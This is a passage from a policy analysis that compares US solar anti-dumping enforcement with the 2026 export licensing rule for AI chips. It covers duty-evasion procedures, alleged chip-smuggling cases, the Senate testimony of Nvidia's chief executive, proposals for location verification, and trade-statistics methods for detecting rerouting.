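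Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

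According to Morrison Foerster, the same rule restored the older licence requirements for three groups of countries that already faced stricter export controls, including the arms-embargoed group, which includes China. Licensing has spread in much the same order as the solar duties, from China in 2022 to some 40 other countries in 2023 and five more in 2026. Here too, the order does not prove that each control diverted chips through the next country, since Singapore and Malaysia were attractive places to build data centres anyway.

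### Two ways of acting against a country

The Commerce Department is responsible for both kinds of measure, but it works under very different rules.

| | Solar findings (2023) | Chip licences (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Request from an American manufacturer | Government decision |
| Evidence | Companies' data and records, tested against the elements of section 781 | Officials' assessment of diversion risk |
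| Notice | Preliminary decision, comments and a hearing | Three days from public filing to effect, comments afterwards |
| Exemption | Cleared exporters, and goods with few Chinese components | Buyers with an American headquarters or parent |
| Individual review | Annual review on request | Licence application |
| Appeal | Court of International Trade, then Federal Circuit | Very limited access to the courts |

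The solar inquiry examined how much work particular factories had done and where their materials had come from. Companies could dispute the figures, and some succeeded. Vietnam Sunergy, for example, persuaded the department to remove it from the list of uncooperative companies. The chip rule's choice of five countries is a prediction about what future buyers will do, which is much harder to disprove. Even if a Malaysian company shows that it still has all its chips, that doesn't establish that Malaysia is a low-risk country.

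The chip rule took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before BIS considers public comments. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, but Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department skip advance notice. Skipping it is sensible because advance notice would let buyers stockpile, as BIS argued in 2022. The solar findings dealt with stockpiling by applying the duty back to the day the inquiry opened, but a licence requirement cannot usefully be backdated. As a concession to honest sellers, BIS gave some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

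Trade law and export controls differ even more in the appeals they allow. Auxin won because a court could review the waiver under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenges to federal agencies. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of BIS's work from that statute. A company that fails to get a licence can still appeal within the Commerce Department, and anyone can bring a constitutional claim. But a Singaporean data centre is unlikely to persuade an American judge that BIS misjudged the risk in Singapore.

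Chip controls also have no company in Auxin's position. Solar duties benefit the American manufacturers that compete with the imports, so those manufacturers have an incentive to collect evidence, file petitions and sue when the government is lenient. Few American companies gain when BIS refuses to license chips for Malaysia. Chip controls therefore depend much more on how strict the administration in office wants to be.

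Some of these differences are justified. BIS cannot easily recover diverted chips, so it has reason to act sooner, and on weaker evidence, than the officials who set duties. The difficulty of recovering chips is less of a reason to keep the criteria vague once the licence requirement is in place. BIS could then, without giving smugglers extra time, publish what it measures in each country and set a date to review the list.

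### American headquarters as a test of risk

The exemption for American companies depends on where a company has its headquarters, which a seller can usually find out more easily than what the company will do with 5,000 chips. An American parent also has offices, bank accounts and managers within reach of American investigators, so the threat of prosecution deters it more than it would a company with only a rented office in Kuala Lumpur. If American companies buy many of the chips in the five countries, exempting them also leaves licensing officers more time to review other buyers.

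But a company's nationality indicates how easily the United States can punish it, which is only loosely related to whether it will divert chips. In the solar case, a rule based on the owner's nationality would probably have reversed some of the department's findings. One of the three exporters that the department cleared, Jinko Solar, belongs to a Chinese group, while the companies penalised for not cooperating included affiliates of South Korea's Samsung and of Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer.

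The solar panel measures were also only partly a test of conduct. Some of the penalised companies may have overlooked a questionnaire, and the department never established what was in their panels. The certificates came closer to testing conduct, because any exporter that had not been penalised could use them if its wafers or components met the origin requirements, whoever owned the factory.

Suppose 100 companies in Malaysia want restricted chips, and BIS requires a licence for all but the 40 that are American. Two of the American companies and six of the other 60 would pass the chips on to China. Those rates are 5 per cent and 10 per cent, so nationality is some indication of risk. But 54 of the 60 companies that have to apply for a licence are honest, and BIS does not review the two dishonest American ones. If BIS spots half of the dishonest applicants, the other three still get chips,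 as do the two dishonest American companies, for a total of five diverters out of eight.

Suppose instead that all 100 companies could buy chips after certifying how they would use them, and that later checks exposed half the false certificates. Four diverters would go undetected instead of five, and none of the 92 honest companies would have to wait for a licence. For solar panels, certificates would be the better system on these numbers.

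For chips, catching diverters before the sale matters more than catching a larger number of them. A licensing officer who spots a diverter can stop the sale, but an inspector who exposes a false certificate has probably arrived after delivery, when the chips may already be in China. In this example, the licence keeps chips from three diverters, while the certificate identifies four who may have already sent them on. A solar certificate also records where a wafer was made, whereas a chip buyer can only promise how it will use the chips, and may break that promise two years later.

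This is a good argument for reviewing risky buyers in advance, but not for exempting American ones. If BIS reviewed all 100 companies and again spotted half of the diverters, it would stop four of them before delivery. The case for the exemption has to rest on the time it saves, the greater threat of punishment and the benefit to American business.

The exemption's wording is another difficulty because, in the rule's summary, it covers a company with either its headquarters or its ultimate parent in the United States. Read literally, this would include an American subsidiary of a Singaporean holding company. If the holding company's real owner were Chinese, the separate headquarters test would still require a licence, but that would help only if someone discovered the owner, which Megaspeed's history suggests can take years. Morrison Foerster refer to "qualifying" American buyers, so the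 detailed conditions may narrow this gap. The seller's reports will at least give BIS a record of who received the chips.

A better model for BIS could be Boviet's clearance, which names both a manufacturer and its supplier. After an inspection, BIS could clear a Malaysian operator to serve only the customers it had declared, and require a new review if the operator took on others. This would reward good conduct while still checking operators before delivery. However, it would take more staff than a headquarters test, and operators would have to show their customer lists to a foreign government.

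### Reactions, and the next country

Singapore's response was restrained. Two of its ministries said they were "studying the details of this new measure carefully" and consulting affected companies and the American authorities, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). They also said they were exploring ways to give Singapore businesses "trusted access" to the technology. This could mean letting local companies qualify on their own record, much as solar exporters can. Singapore has more reason to negotiate than to protest, because the Commerce Secretary can change the list and the rule also provides for consequences for governments that tolerate evasion.

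The chip industry and its lawyers have so far concentrated on working out who needs a licence. Morrison Foerster writes that companies expected only some parts of the rule, and that it will have major implications for many industries. American cloud companies benefit if their local competitors have to wait for chips, but they must also meet new requirements for due diligence on their own Chinese customers.

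A licence requirement for five countries also gives smugglers a reason to ship through a sixth. They can move much faster than a solar manufacturer, which has to build a factory, install machinery and train workers. Someone diverting chips needs a newly registered company, a plausible order and space in a warehouse or data centre. Once BIS notices the new route, it can respond faster too, because the Commerce Secretary can add a country without a petition, an investigation or a finding of injury.

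The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing would have left few routes for diverting chips through intermediary countries, but it would have imposed paperwork on many countries with no record of diversion, which was one reason companies and foreign governments objected to it. The administration abolished that system and named five countries instead. This spared most of the world the paperwork, but it means the administration has to pursue diversion from one country to the next, as the solar petitioners have done since 2012.

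## Proving a breach: declarations, certificates and location checks

Officials must also be able to prove that someone has broken a rule. To enforce a duty, they usually test an importer's statement about where its goods came from, but to enforce chip export controls they may have to trace users the seller has never dealt with.

### A complaint under the Enforce and Protect Act

The Enforce and Protect Act of 2015 sets out the main American procedure against false declarations that reduce an anti-dumping or countervailing duty. A case usually begins with an accusation filed with US customs. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the accuser can be a competing importer, a federal agency, or an American manufacturer, wholesaler, union or trade association.

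Under the Act, an importer commits evasion by bringing in goods that a duty order covers and paying too little duty, or none, through a false statement or an omission that matters to the duty. In the valve example, an American valve maker would allege that the valves came from country A, that the importer declared them as products of B, and that customs therefore failed to collect $30 on each.

| Stage | Deadline | What customs needs |
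|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | 15 working days after receiving a complete allegation | Information that reasonably suggests evasion |
| Interim measures | 90 days after opening | Reasonable suspicion |
| Decision | 300 days after opening, or 360 in a complicated case | Substantial evidence |
| Internal review, if a party requests it | 60 working days | A fresh examination of the record |

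Under interim measures, customs stops settling the final bill on suspect shipments and can demand cash deposits at the full duty rate on new ones. The importer often first learns of the investigation at this point. Many importers could afford a 30 per cent deposit on valves for a year, but a deposit of 254 per cent, the default rate in the solar case, could end the trade before customs reaches a decision.

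Customs can find evasion without proving that the importer meant to cheat. It has to show that the importer's statement was false and reduced the duty, with an exception for isolated clerical errors. An importer that trusted a supplier's forged certificate therefore still owes $300,000 on 10,000 valves. The importer mainly owes the duty it should have paid in the first place. To add a penalty, customs has to use a different law and show at least negligence.

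The statement does have to be false, however. Diamond Tools Technology imported sawblades that a factory in Thailand had made from Chinese parts, and declared them Thai. A previous Commerce Department ruling supported that declaration, although the department later extended the duty on Chinese sawblades to such blades. The US Court of International Trade held in 2022 that the company's earlier declarations were not false.

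In August 2025 the Commerce Department filed its own duty evasion allegation for the first time, against importers of threaded steel rod from India. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Secures Win Following First-Time Duty Evasion Filing with CBP* (2026) reports that customs found evasion by 14 importers on 30 July 2026. They had claimed a zero duty rate meant for "all other" Indian companies instead of paying the rate assigned to their own producer or exporter. The evasion concerned which company was behind the goods rather than which country, so the case is a closer parallel to a false end user than most customs cases. But the officials could compare each claim with a list of rates the department had set, whereas BIS has no such list of who will be using a server next year.

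### Secret evidence and the pencil factory

*Royal Brush Manufacturing v. United States* (2023) concerned pencils that Royal Brush, an American company, imported from the Philippines. A competitor, Dixon Ticonderoga, alleged that the pencils were made in China. Customs officers visited the Philippine manufacturer and concluded that it could not have made as many pencils as it had shipped. They treated the manufacturer's production figures as confidential and blacked them out in the report they gave Royal Brush.

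The company therefore had to respond to a calculation without seeing the numbers. The Federal Circuit held that this violated the company's constitutional right to due process. Customs had argued that Congress had not authorised it to share such information under a protective order, which lets lawyers see confidential evidence if they promise not to pass it on. The court said the right to see the evidence did not depend on a statute. Customs introduced protective orders for these investigations in 2024.

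This makes the procedure fairer and probably more accurate, since an importer may know that a factory runs a second shift or has another building. Export licensing has no close equivalent. BIS may refuse a licence for a Malaysian data centre because of intelligence reports that the operator never sees, and a foreign company has a much weaker claim to constitutional protection than an American importer does. Some of this secrecy is justified, since revealing the evidence could expose an informant or show smugglers which routes officials are watching. But it also means nobody outside the government can correct a mistake.

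### Cases and duties since 2015

The Act regularly produces public results. Customs announced in July 2026 that it had uncovered more than $1 billion in additional duties owed, according to HSToday's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion*. The agency said this was 300 per cent above the programme's annual average, which implies an average of about $250 million a year. It had issued 14 decisions in 2026, on products including solar cells, lumber and metal lockers, and had sent investigators to factories in Mexico, Thailand, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

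The $1 billion is the amount owed, and customs may eventually collect much less. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg also note that the agency did not say what period the figure covers, though it appears to be about a year. The total depends heavily on duty rates, so a record year could reflect higher duties as much as better detection.

### What the seller of a chip has to know

BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them, so a company cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

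BIS publishes lists of "red flags" to help sellers apply this standard. These include a buyer with almost no business history, an order that does not suit the buyer's business, and reluctance to say who will use the goods. A seller that notices one is supposed to find an innocent explanation before shipping. If it can't, it should hold the order or ask BIS.

The usual document is an end-user statement, in which the buyer says who will use the goods, where and for what. It is harder to verify than a solar exporter's certificate but can still be useful if the seller checks it. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men whom prosecutors accuse of naming false buyers in Thailand. In October 2023 one of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, of which 600 contained restricted chips. A supplier's own checks stopped the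 sale, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. Some suppliers will therefore act on their checks even when it means losing a very large order.

Site visits are harder to fake than documents, but they show only what is there on the day. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia required an inspection to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted. BIS has few people to make such visits itself. Gerut reports that Congress gave the agency another $44 million to combat illicit exports, and that the administration has requested 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the export control workforce.

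### Licences that do not depend on knowledge

If an American company sells servers to a Malaysian dealer and the servers end up with a Chinese-owned firm, a rule based on knowledge requires BIS to establish who owns the final buyer and to prove what the American company knew. Even a complete record of the shipment is therefore not enough to prove a breach.

The November 2026 licence requirement removes much of this difficulty. If the American company shipped the servers to Malaysia without a licence and no exemption applied, it broke the rule whatever it believed about the dealer. To prove the breach, BIS needs only the shipping record and its own licence records. It can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, just as a false declaration is enough under the Enforce and Protect Act. Prosecutors must still show that the breach was wilful to win a criminal conviction.

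The licence also lets BIS act on its doubts before delivery. It can refuse an application because the buyer's story is unconvincing, whereas after delivery it would have to prove that the story was false. BIS still has to find out about any later resale. The dealer needs permission for that resale too, so its ignorance is no defence, but a sale between two firms in Kuala Lumpur leaves no record at an American port. The exemption for American buyers also means that someone still has to establish who the buyer's parent company is.

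Section 744.24, the rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies, still depends on the seller's knowledge when it ships the chips. In Malaysia and the other four countries, BIS can ask about a data centre's customers when it reviews the licence. But suppose a data centre in Japan tells its supplier that all its customers are Japanese, then turns out to have a large Chinese tenant. If no other rule required a licence, BIS would have to show that the supplier had reason to doubt that claim. BIS could more easily prove a case against the data centre, which knows who its customers are.

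### $2.5 billion of servers and $510 million in China

In March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of masterminding a scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. According to Gerut, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Supermicro is not a defendant.

The allegations are strongest at the start of the route. Supermicro has invoices for what it sold, and the indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, reached China in April and May 2025. For most of the rest, prosecutors reason from the buyer's capacity. They say the buyer, which they call Company-1, "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it was buying, and that third-party brokers moved most of the servers on.

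Customs reasoned in much the same way that the Philippine pencil factory was too small to have made all the pencils. A buyer with too little space cannot be running all the servers, but the inference is weaker here because it shows only that some servers went elsewhere, not that they reached China. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of them did.

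Prosecutors may have an easier time proving knowledge here than in most chip cases, because they say the defendants directed Company-1's orders. If that is right, the sellers knew where the servers were going. In an ordinary chain of sales, the manufacturer knows only the next buyer, and each later company has a plausible reason for not knowing what happened further along.

Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public. The hold resembles the interim measures in a duty case, which also begin on suspicion alone. But customs publishes its notices, so an importer's competitors and customers can see them, while another server maker might not have heard about the hold on Company-1. Export investigations also have no deadline like the one in the Enforce and Protect Act, and a lawyer quoted by Gerut says most take years.

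### Jensen Huang before the Senate

*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing on 3 December 2026 with concerns about "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds". These problems require different kinds of proof. An investigator can show smuggling by finding a chip in China, but a remote user may leave evidence only in a data centre's customer accounts.

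In May 2025, Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence" that Nvidia's chips were being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He later told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening. According to an unofficial transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), he described how Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines for data centres and cloud companies, with "sources of leakages" along the way.

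In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he did not think Nvidia had supplied restricted chips to anyone it "believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. That could be true without settling whether Nvidia met the knowledge standard, because a seller can be aware of a high probability that a customer is diverting chips and still believe, or hope, that it isn't. The statement also covers only Nvidia's own customers, and much of the suspected diversion involves those customers' own customers.

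Nvidia's visit to Megaspeed illustrates the difficulty. Huang said that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list because of the refusal. Later in the Senate hearing, according to Decoding Fox News, Huang added that the listing had nothing to do with ownership, since he remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner.

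In a duty investigation, customs can respond to a refusal like this by assuming that the missing information is unfavorable to the company. For a chip seller, the refusal is a red flag, but the other suppliers that kept selling to Megaspeed may not have known about it. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang, when pressed on companies that rent out computing power, said the final users were "not my customers". He called knowing who they are "a real problem for the world".

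According to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know, and a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told the company. Those letters may settle more than Huang's recollections can. If officials warned Nvidia about a specific customer and it then sold more to that customer, that would be strong evidence of knowledge, while a general warning about smuggling in Southeast Asia would prove much less. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department so far has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

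Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees "at a minimum, a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. That warning holds even if investigators clear Nvidia, because a company can look into its own customers but cannot demand records from a buyer three sales down the chain.

### Who gains from reporting a breach

The American valve maker loses sales to mislabelled valves. It knows what a valve costs to make, notices when a competitor's price is impossibly low, and can pay lawyers to assemble the evidence. Dixon Ticonderoga was in the same position over the pencils. Trade associations also help. KCMA's *Tariff Evasion Keeps Hitting the Kitchen Cabinet Industry*, for example, covers enforcement cases for American cabinet makers. US customs therefore gets a lot of investigative work for free. According to Texas Border Business,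 one customs summary counted nearly 1,200 allegations about lost revenue under investigation.

Competitors have an interest in accusing importers of evasion, because an accusation that leads to interim measures can damage a rival even if customs later finds no evasion. This is one reason the importer's right to see the evidence matters.

Chip diversion seldom produces a complainant like the injured valve maker, because everyone along the chain has been paid. The closest equivalent is an honest server company that refused a suspicious order and saw a less careful competitor take it. That company also has the order itself, which is useful evidence. BIS could require sellers to report the orders they refuse, as banks report suspicious transactions, and could then warn other suppliers. This would cost the honest company little and make it harder for a rejected buyer to buy elsewhere.

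### Rewards for informants

Another way to supply the missing incentive is to pay for information, and American law already does something similar for customs fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the government, including by avoiding customs duties, and usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The Justice Department uses the same law in its trade fraud cases. IRS's *Trade Fraud Task Force surpasses $1 billion in recoveries and charged losses* (2026) reports that the department's task force passed $1 billion in less than a year, although this total includes losses that prosecutors have alleged but not yet proved.

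The False Claims Act is a poor fit for chips because exporting a chip without a licence does not avoid a payment owed to the government. A Senate bill introduced in April 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would instead have BIS pay informants a share of the fines from export cases. It does not appear to be one of the three export-control bills that congressional leaders have agreed to add to this year's defence bill.

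Rewards for informants should work quite well against this kind of scheme, because moving thousands of servers takes warehouse staff, technicians, brokers and accountants, any of whom may know that the official destination is false. The case of the alleged Thai buyers, for instance, rests partly on messages among the accused, which an insider could have handed over years earlier.

The proposal's weakness is that a share of a fine is worth something only if somebody pays the fine. An employee who reports a large American manufacturer might become rich, while one who reports a shell company in Malaysia with no American assets might lose a job and get nothing. Yet the best evidence is likely to be at the shell company. BIS could deal with this by paying a fixed sum for information that stops a shipment or locates diverted chips, whether or not anyone pays a fine. That would also reward early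 reports, whereas a share of the fine gives informants a reason to wait while the scheme grows.

### Chips that report their location

Location verification would replace some of these witnesses with a measurement. The chip exchanges signed messages with a server at a known location, and the server times the reply. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites Tim Fist, a former engineer, who expects this method to identify the country a chip is in.

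The timing gives a maximum distance. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that is meant to be near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in China. A reply from Hong Kong, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. But a reply that takes 40 milliseconds does not prove that the chip is in Hong Kong, since a slow connection in Kuala Lumpur could cause the same delay. The method is therefore much more reliable for clearing an honest operator than for proving a breach.

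Without the signature, another machine could respond in the chip's place. A chip that does not respond might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security. BIS could handle these cases much as the Commerce Department handled solar panels without a certificate. A missing response would not prove diversion, but the operator would have to account for the chip before receiving any more.

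If such checks had been running, they could have narrowed down what happened to the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's equipment. They would not have shown who was renting the others, because a chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. Location verification therefore addresses smuggling, but enforcing the rule on rented computing will still depend on operators' customer records.

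### The Chip Security Act and its critics

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). It would require exported AI chips to have some means of detecting diversion. In November 2026 the Senate was considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott, whose approval was the last that supporters needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills. The Chip Security Act appears to be one of them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good, though the final text was still to come.

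The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites working prototypes on the H100 and Nvidia's own description of location software as "technically feasible to develop".

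Nvidia has since deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate would help detect smuggling, so it is hard to argue that the technology is infeasible. The industry's better argument is that a method that works on a few cooperative machines may produce many false alarms across millions of chips. But trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, and nobody can do that without first deploying it. BIS could start with new shipments to the five countries and see how many honest operators fail the test.

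Nvidia has also objected to back doors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, because hackers or a hostile government might use them. Foster's original idea included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. But CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that an early draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Timing a chip's reply is far less intrusive, though it gives foreign customers another reason to wonder what else an American chip might report.

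Other critics find the bill too weak. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic on-site audits" instead of electronic checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move equipment beforehand, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends the audit option as necessary for data centres that stay offline. Both are right, and the department could satisfy both by making the audits unannounced.

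That version would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement, which would then apply when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. The requirement would apparently not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with the same user for the same purpose. The new checks would therefore pose little risk to smugglers who have already moved their chips to China, unless those chips came back into the legal market.

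Huang warned the senators that some customers and countries might refuse location checks. This is less of an obstacle for chips that need a licence, because BIS could make the checks a condition of the licence. Customers would then have to object before receiving the chips.

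## What trade statistics can show about rerouting

A location check covers one chip, and a customs investigation usually covers a few importers. Trade statistics cover everything that companies declare, so economists use them to estimate how much rerouting there is and where it occurs. Published figures are mostly totals by product and country, without company names. Investigators can use them to find suspicious routes, but the figures seldom prove that anyone broke a rule.

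### Two countries' records of the same trade

When goods move from Hong Kong to mainland China, customs authorities on both sides record them. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics. The two totals should be about equal but seldom match exactly. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. The exporting country may also record only the next stop, while the importing country records where the goods were made.

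To separate cheating from these ordinary discrepancies, Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports of each product to China with China's recorded imports of it from Hong Kong in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). Chinese importers paid tax on the value they declared, so they gained by declaring less, while Hong Kong exporters had little reason to misstate anything. Freight and delays should affect lightly and heavily taxed products about equally, but the gap widened by about 3 per cent for each extra percentage point of tax.

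If Chinese customs recorded the full $100 of a lightly taxed product, it would record only about $74 of every $100 of a similar product taxed 10 percentage points higher (100 ÷ 1.03¹⁰). The gap was also larger when closely related products had lower taxes, which suggests that some importers declared their goods as something else to pay less tax.

A gap that grows with a tariff is not always due to fraud, however, as the correctly labelled olive oil from Spain showed.

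Mirror statistics can also miss fraud completely. Suppose a company ships valves from country A to country B, relabels them and sends them to the United States as products of B. The export and import records match for both trips, even though the importer has evaded the US duty on valves from A.

### Matching trade into and out of a third country

The relabelled valves leave another trace, because A's exports to B rise and so do B's exports to the United States. Xuepeng Liu and Huimin Shi looked for this pattern in *Anti-dumping Duty Circumvention through Trade Rerouting* (2019). As Barbaglia, Croux and Wilms explain in *Detecting Anti-dumping Circumvention* (2022), Liu and Shi found that American imports from third countries were more closely correlated with Chinese exports to those countries when the United States had an anti-dumping duty on the product.

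Barbaglia and colleagues developed a version for the European Union that does not require guessing the third country in advance. For each product and month, they added China's exports to a third country to that country's exports to the EU, then summed the results over all third countries. They then tested whether this index changed while an EU duty was in force, using at least 121 products without duties as a comparison. The best version of the test detected 86 per cent of the products that the EU had investigated for circumvention.

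In a sample of only 18 products, the test flagged 12 of the 14 that the EU had investigated and two of the four that it had not. It therefore agreed with the EU on 14 products, counting the 12 investigated products it flagged and the two uninvestigated ones it did not. A rule that flagged every product would also have agreed on 14.

Four products are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but that rate matters to a customs agency screening thousands of products. Suppose companies are rerouting 20 products out of 1,000. The test would detect about 17 of them. If it also flagged half of the other 980, it would produce 490 false alarms, and only about 3 per cent of the flagged products would be real cases. If the false-alarm rate were 10 per cent, that share would still be only about 15 per cent.

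The EU's investigations are also an imperfect benchmark, because opening one does not establish circumvention and the EU may have missed some cases. One of the four products it had not investigated was fabric made from glass-fibre rovings, much like the product in the later PGTEX Morocco case.

Barbaglia and colleagues propose the index as an early warning, which investigators would follow up by examining company accounts. This use is sensible, but their sample is too small to show that the index would save investigators any work. Because the index adds the two flows together, it can also rise when China sells more to a third country for that country's own use, even if nothing extra goes on to Europe.

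### Vietnam measured three ways

Counting only the goods that could have made both trips avoids that problem. Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *Exports in Disguise?* to Vietnam's trade after the United States put new tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. They used records of individual shipments to find products, defined by eight-digit customs codes, that arrived from China and left for the United States in the same quarter. If Vietnam imported $10 million of a product from China and exported $8 million of it to the United States, companies could have rerouted at most $8 million.

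The result depends heavily on how close together the import and the export have to be.

| Where the two flows must match | Share of Vietnam's exports to the US, 2021 | Value | Share in the later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in Vietnam | 16.5% | $15.9 billion | 18.2% |
| In the same province | 6.5% | $6.3 billion | 7.4% |
| In the same firm | 1.7% | $1.6 billion | 1.8% |

The national figure for rerouting is too high because it counts cases such as combed wool yarn. Vietnam imported this yarn from China in 2021 and exported the same product to the United States. But clothing makers in two provinces used most of the Chinese yarn, and most of the exports came from a Swiss-owned yarn factory in another province, so the provincial measure does not count this trade as rerouting.

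The figure for single firms is probably too low, because one company can import the goods and another can relabel and export them. In an American customs case about cabinets, all the companies involved were in the same Vietnamese province. Iyoha and colleagues therefore prefer the provincial measure, reasoning that cooperating companies would avoid paying to truck goods across the country.

Broad product codes cause a similar error. A company that imports refrigerator parts from China and exports finished display refrigerators looks like a rerouter under a four-digit code, which covers both, but not under six-digit codes, which separate them.

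In their later revision, Iyoha and colleagues find that 5.8 per cent of Vietnam's exports to the United States already counted as rerouted by the provincial measure in 2018, when the tariffs were just beginning. Vietnam's total exports to the United States grew by $52.8 billion between 2018 and 2021. Rerouting accounts for 8.8 per cent of that growth and value added in Vietnam for 39.8 per cent. Most of the rest was imported materials, including Chinese materials that account for 20.4 per cent of the growth. Vietnamese exports therefore relied heavily on China, but relabelled Chinese goods were a fairly small part of the increase.

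More than half of the rerouting that the tariffs caused went through firms with owners in China or Hong Kong, and nearly all of it went through newly established firms. The 2025 version concludes that duties based on ownership would probably work better than duties based on country of origin. The evidence from Vietnam therefore somewhat supports BIS's headquarters test and its suspicion of buyers with almost no business history.

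In *Just passing through?*, a study for the Kiel Centre for Globalization, Zou and Gong (2026) followed about 1,360 companies in Vietnam that had exported to the United States in 2017. They compared companies whose products faced large US tariff increases if made in China with those whose products faced small ones. The more exposed companies began re-exporting finished Chinese goods in the third quarter of 2018, as soon as the main tariffs took effect, and their re-exports rose by 35 per cent relative to the others.

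Exports of goods processed from Chinese materials took longer to rise than re-exports of finished goods. Zou and Gong found no measurable increase until after May 2019, when the United States raised its tariff on the largest group of Chinese products from 10 to 25 per cent. By the third quarter of that year, exports of processed goods had risen by 98 per cent relative to those of less exposed companies, compared with 75 per cent for re-exported finished goods. Relabelling takes much less time than setting up a factory, so a jump in trade within months of a new duty is more suspicious than the same jump a year later.

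The Kiel study may understate the early response because its sample leaves out companies that started exporting after 2017, and new firms did most of the additional rerouting that Iyoha and colleagues found. The study also matches goods by very broad product groups, so a company that imports one finished electrical product and exports a different one can count as a transshipper.

### The White House's list of 40 economies

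In August 2026 the president's trade office used much broader measures. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) lists 38 economies, counting the European Union as one, that it associates with a high risk of illegal transshipment to avoid American tariffs. They range from Canada, Japan and Switzerland to Laos and Uzbekistan. All five countries in the November chip rule are on the list, but that is weak evidence about any of them because the list also includes most of America's largest trading partners.

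A chart in the report shows China's share of American imports falling after 2018 while the combined share of the listed economies rises. The White House considers the match between the two trends "unlikely to be explained by chance alone". A simpler explanation is that import shares add up to 100 per cent and the listed economies supply most of what the United States does not buy from China, so their share will almost certainly rise if China's falls for any reason.

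The report acknowledges that some of the shift came from legitimate changes in production and investment. It gives five estimates of the annual value of illegal transshipment, but these measure quite different things.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $40 billion | Rerouted trade in 2023, from a statistical model |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $60 billion | Midpoint of a range from $34.2 billion to $89.6 billion, based on matching changes in trade |
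| Exiger, a supply-chain company | $75 billion | Midpoint between suspicious shipments of $51.1 billion and an upper limit of about $100 billion |
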